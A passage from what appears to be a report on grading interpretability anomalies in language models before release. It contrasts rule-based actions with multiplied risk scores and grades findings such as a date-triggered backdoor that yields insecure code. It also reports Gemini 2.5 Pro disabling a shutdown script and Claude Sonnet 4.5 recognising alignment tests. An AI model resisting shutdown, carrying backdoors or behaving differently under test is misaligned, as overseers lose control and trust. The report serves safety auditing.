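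| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | No figures |

The implied figures differ by a factor of about 1,000. None of these documents proposes them as the value of a life, but anyone who converted all harms to a single number would have to choose one. Auditors can avoid that choice by rating each kind of harm separately and using the worst rating. The thresholds apply to outcomes that a whole model could help cause, so an auditor who finds a suspicious latent still has to show how it could lead to one.

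### Seven questions about an anomaly

The following procedure is original to this report. It combines the scales above with the tests described in earlier sections, and nobody has validated it in real audits.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that answers it | Counts as "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Is the anomaly in the model, or does the tool create it? | A second training run, a different kind of tool, random controls, raw activations | Only one tool shows it, or the checks disagree |
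| Effect | Does it cause or reliably signal a behavior? | Ablation while it is active, steering at normal strengths with random controls; for a signal, its error rates on new cases | It was inactive in every test, or backups may have hidden its effect |
| Harm | What is the worst credible result of that behavior? | A written chain of steps from the behavior to the harm, which experts in the subject have checked | Nobody has tried to write the chain |
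| Reach | Which inputs activate it, and could an adversary supply them? | Searches of ordinary use, trigger searches, attacks by a red team | Nobody has found an activating input, or nobody has searched beyond ordinary use |
| Safeguards | Would something else stop the behavior? | Tests that provoke the behavior on purpose and count how often safeguards stop it | The safeguards exist, but nobody has tested them on this behavior |
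| Persistence | Does it survive further training? | The same tests after each round of training, including training meant to remove it | The weights have changed since the last test |
| Understanding | Can investigators predict when it will be active and what it will do? | Predictions that they wrote down before testing new cases | They have only a label, or an explanation they made up afterwards |

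Harm has three levels. Minor harm is limited and easy to reverse, such as a garbled answer. Serious harm includes injury, a break-in, or other major damage that is hard to undo. Catastrophic harm exceeds a threshold that the developer has published in advance. A harm is credible if every step in the chain of events leading to it is possible with the access the model will actually have. A latent's label can suggest such a chain, but it isn't evidence for any of the steps.

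"Unknown" should be a recorded answer, because a blank is easy to mistake for "no". Security researchers who tried early versions of *FLARE-AI*'s reporting form noticed that it lacked "unknown" options, and Longpre and colleagues added them.

### Why multiplied ratings mislead

It is tempting to turn the seven answers into numbers and multiply them. Engineers have long experience with this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways each part of a product could fail. They traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), how often it occurs ($O$) and how hard it is to detect ($D$), and calculate a risk priority number:

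$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D.$$

Because the risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, a low rating can offset a high one. Suppose a backdoor gets 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence because ordinary users never type the trigger, and 5 for detection, so its RPN is 50. A glitch token that often garbles answers gets 3, 6 and 5, for an RPN of 90. Engineers who worked in order of RPN would fix the glitch token first, although an attacker could use the backdoor at any time.

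The ranking also depends on which numbers stand for low, medium and high, and no experiment can determine which numbers are right. Ratings are usually ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the MIT tracker's severity values as ordinal. Suppose finding A has high harm and low reach, finding B is medium on both, and a finding's score is its harm multiplied by its reach. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, A scores 3 and B scores 4. If high counts as 5 instead, the order of the levels stays the same, but A scores 5 and moves ahead of B.

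Weights cause the same problem when analysts add scores instead of multiplying them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigned a weight to each severity level for incidents with self-driving vehicles and presented the weights as an assumption. It rated 96% of the incidents as negligible or minor, and only three incidents got 10, the highest weight it used. A trend in the weighted totals can therefore depend heavily on the weight given to those three.

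An RPN also doesn't show which ratings produced it. It can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, and very different failures can have the same one. For example, ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, as do 3, 4 and 5. Unknown ratings are a worse problem, because the form requires a single number. If nobody knows how hard the backdoor is to detect, its RPN could be anything from 10 to 100. In 2019 the US and German car industries replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings and puts the most emphasis on severity.

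Auditors who have measured probabilities and costs should still multiply them, because halving a probability halves the expected cost. This reasoning doesn't apply to ratings, because a reach rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much reach as a rating of 2.

### Rules for choosing an action

The procedure replaces the product with four rules. Auditors use the first one that applies:

1. **Record** the anomaly if it is an artifact, or if its worst credible harm is minor. Developers can still repair it as an ordinary bug.
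2. **Investigate** it by a fixed date if the harm could be serious or catastrophic, but nobody has established that the anomaly is real or that it causes or signals the behavior.
3. **Restrict** the release if the anomaly does cause or signal such behavior, but tests show that safeguards stop the behavior or that limits on the release keep the anomaly out of reach. For catastrophic harm, require at least two safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.
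4. **Hold the release** in all other cases.

If nobody has tried to work out the harm, the auditors do that before they use the rules.

An anomaly with an unknown effect leads to an investigation, while one with a demonstrated link to serious harm leads to a hold if its reach is unknown or the safeguards are untested. An SAE can have millions of latents whose effects nobody has tested, so holding a release for each of them would stop every release. Few anomalies have a demonstrated link to serious harm, so it is practical for a developer to assume the worst about whatever it hasn't tested in those cases. OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

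If an investigation is still open on the release date, a named person needs to decide how to proceed. That person should estimate the chance of danger across all open cases together, because ten small risks can add up to a large one.

When developers can lift a restriction or a hold depends on how persistent the anomaly is and how well investigators understand it. If the behavior comes back after training meant to remove it, one successful test after retraining isn't enough to justify lifting the restriction or hold. If investigators can't predict when the anomaly will be active, a new test in which the behavior doesn't appear is weak evidence that it is gone.

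### Five findings graded

The table applies the procedure to five findings from earlier sections. We assume that a company wants to release the model as a general assistant or, in the last column, as a coding assistant.

| | Massive activation (LLaMA2-7B) | Glitch token | "CCP alignment" latent (Qwen3-8B) | "Toxic persona" latent (GPT-4o) | Reconstructed trigger (Phi-4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
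| Reality | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Effect | Supports ordinary performance | Garbled answers; more unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals on some political topics; propaganda when amplified | Malicious answers | Insecure code |
| Harm | None known | Serious if it helps someone get around safeguards | Disputed | Serious | Serious |
| Reach | Almost every text | Anyone who enters the token | Ordinary political questions | Fine-tuning on bad data; other routes unknown | Anyone who includes the date |
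| Safeguards | Not needed | Replacing the token fixes most cases | Unknown | Monitoring the latent detects known cases | Unknown |
| Persistence | Unknown | Likely until the token gets more training | Likely, since a model built from Qwen3 8B has a similar latent | Misalignment is easy to reverse; the latent may remain | Likely, since similar backdoors survived safety training |
| Understanding | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
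| Action | Record | Restrict: replace the token in all inputs | Restrict: keep the model out of news and teaching | Restrict: check the latent after every fine-tuning | Hold |

Reasonable graders would disagree about several of these. The massive activation is the easiest case, but a cautious grader might investigate it in a model trained to forget dangerous knowledge, because one study describes attention sinks as a gateway for backdoors in such training.

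For the glitch token, the grade depends on what the assistant can do. In a chatbot that recommends films, even a failed safeguard would probably do little harm, so "record" is enough. In an agent that reads databases and sends payments, one misread name could cause a serious loss. Graders could also disagree about the repair. Replacing the token worked for 85% of glitch tokens on simple tasks, but that doesn't prove that it restores a safeguard. A strict grader would choose "hold" if the repair hadn't been tested on harmful requests.

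Two graders could accept the results of every experiment on the CCP latent and still choose different actions. One might regard a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings as minor, because the user can look them up elsewhere. Another might call the damage to public knowledge serious, because millions of students could be using the same model. More interpretability research won't settle this disagreement, which is about values and the deployment. If the model were deployed as a coding assistant, both graders might choose "record".

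The severity of the toxic persona latent depends on which model the auditors are grading. Steering the original GPT-4o with this latent produced the bad behavior, but outside users can't steer a closed model. If the company offers fine-tuning, a customer with faulty data could activate the latent by accident. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can activate it on purpose, and the company can no longer check the latent after every fine-tuning. A strict grader would therefore hold the release of the weights. Deleting the latent may not be a good remedy, because its activation sometimes gives an early warning of misalignment.

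Some graders might choose "restrict" for the trigger if a code analyzer checked every answer before the user saw it. They would first have to show that the analyzer catches the kinds of security holes this backdoor produces. Filtering out the known date would not be enough, because fragments of the trigger and other strings can also set off a backdoor.

### How much effort unexplained anomalies deserve

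Many anomalies will have no known effect and no explanation. If nobody can credibly describe how one could cause serious harm, auditors following these rules record it and take no further action. Whether that is too lax depends partly on how much of a network researchers need to understand, and interpretability researchers disagree about this.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues for understanding networks as fully as possible in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in every test, but researchers who understood the mechanism could tell them apart. Gao compares this to fixing software with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind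 of model.

Gao points to recent progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained roughly as complex behaviors with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be simple, so the result doesn't yet apply to existing ones. Gao acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

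A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable. To be certain of an explanation, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it, and self-repair makes this hard in practice as well as in theory. If they settle for a good approximation, the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out that approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The approach starts from a behavior that matters and uses the simplest method that works. The team's best argument is that it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but later concluded that it had learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs did poorly on several of those tasks.

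The team also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or accept the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team found this explanation without examining any activations.

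Partial understanding was also enough to grade the severity of an anomaly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized Anthropic's alignment tests. Its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers steered it with a direction they found from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Supporters of the ambitious approach can reply that neither case establishes the mechanism. The Gemini result depends on written reasoning, which a scheming model could fake. In the Claude case, suppressing one direction might have caused misbehavior in some other way, and the DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, so a demand for early practical results might have stopped them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority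 of progress comes from small steps.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't use the model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever competes best, even if it explains little. The DeepMind team answers that understanding can itself be the task. For example, researchers can use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving users, then test the prediction.

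The pragmatic side has the better case for release decisions. Nobody can fully explain a large model, so requiring an explanation for every anomaly would block all releases, including those of safe models. The ambitious side is more convincing where behavioral tests are least reliable, such as with models that recognize tests or might contain backdoors, because a lack of visible effects is then weak evidence that an anomaly is harmless.

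Auditors could therefore reserve part of their time for a random sample of unexplained anomalies, drawing more of it from models that detect when they are being tested. The DeepMind team suggests a similar limit for open-ended research and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Auditors could keep working on an anomaly if the work leads to a correct prediction about behavior. Otherwise, they could return the anomaly to the record with a review date.
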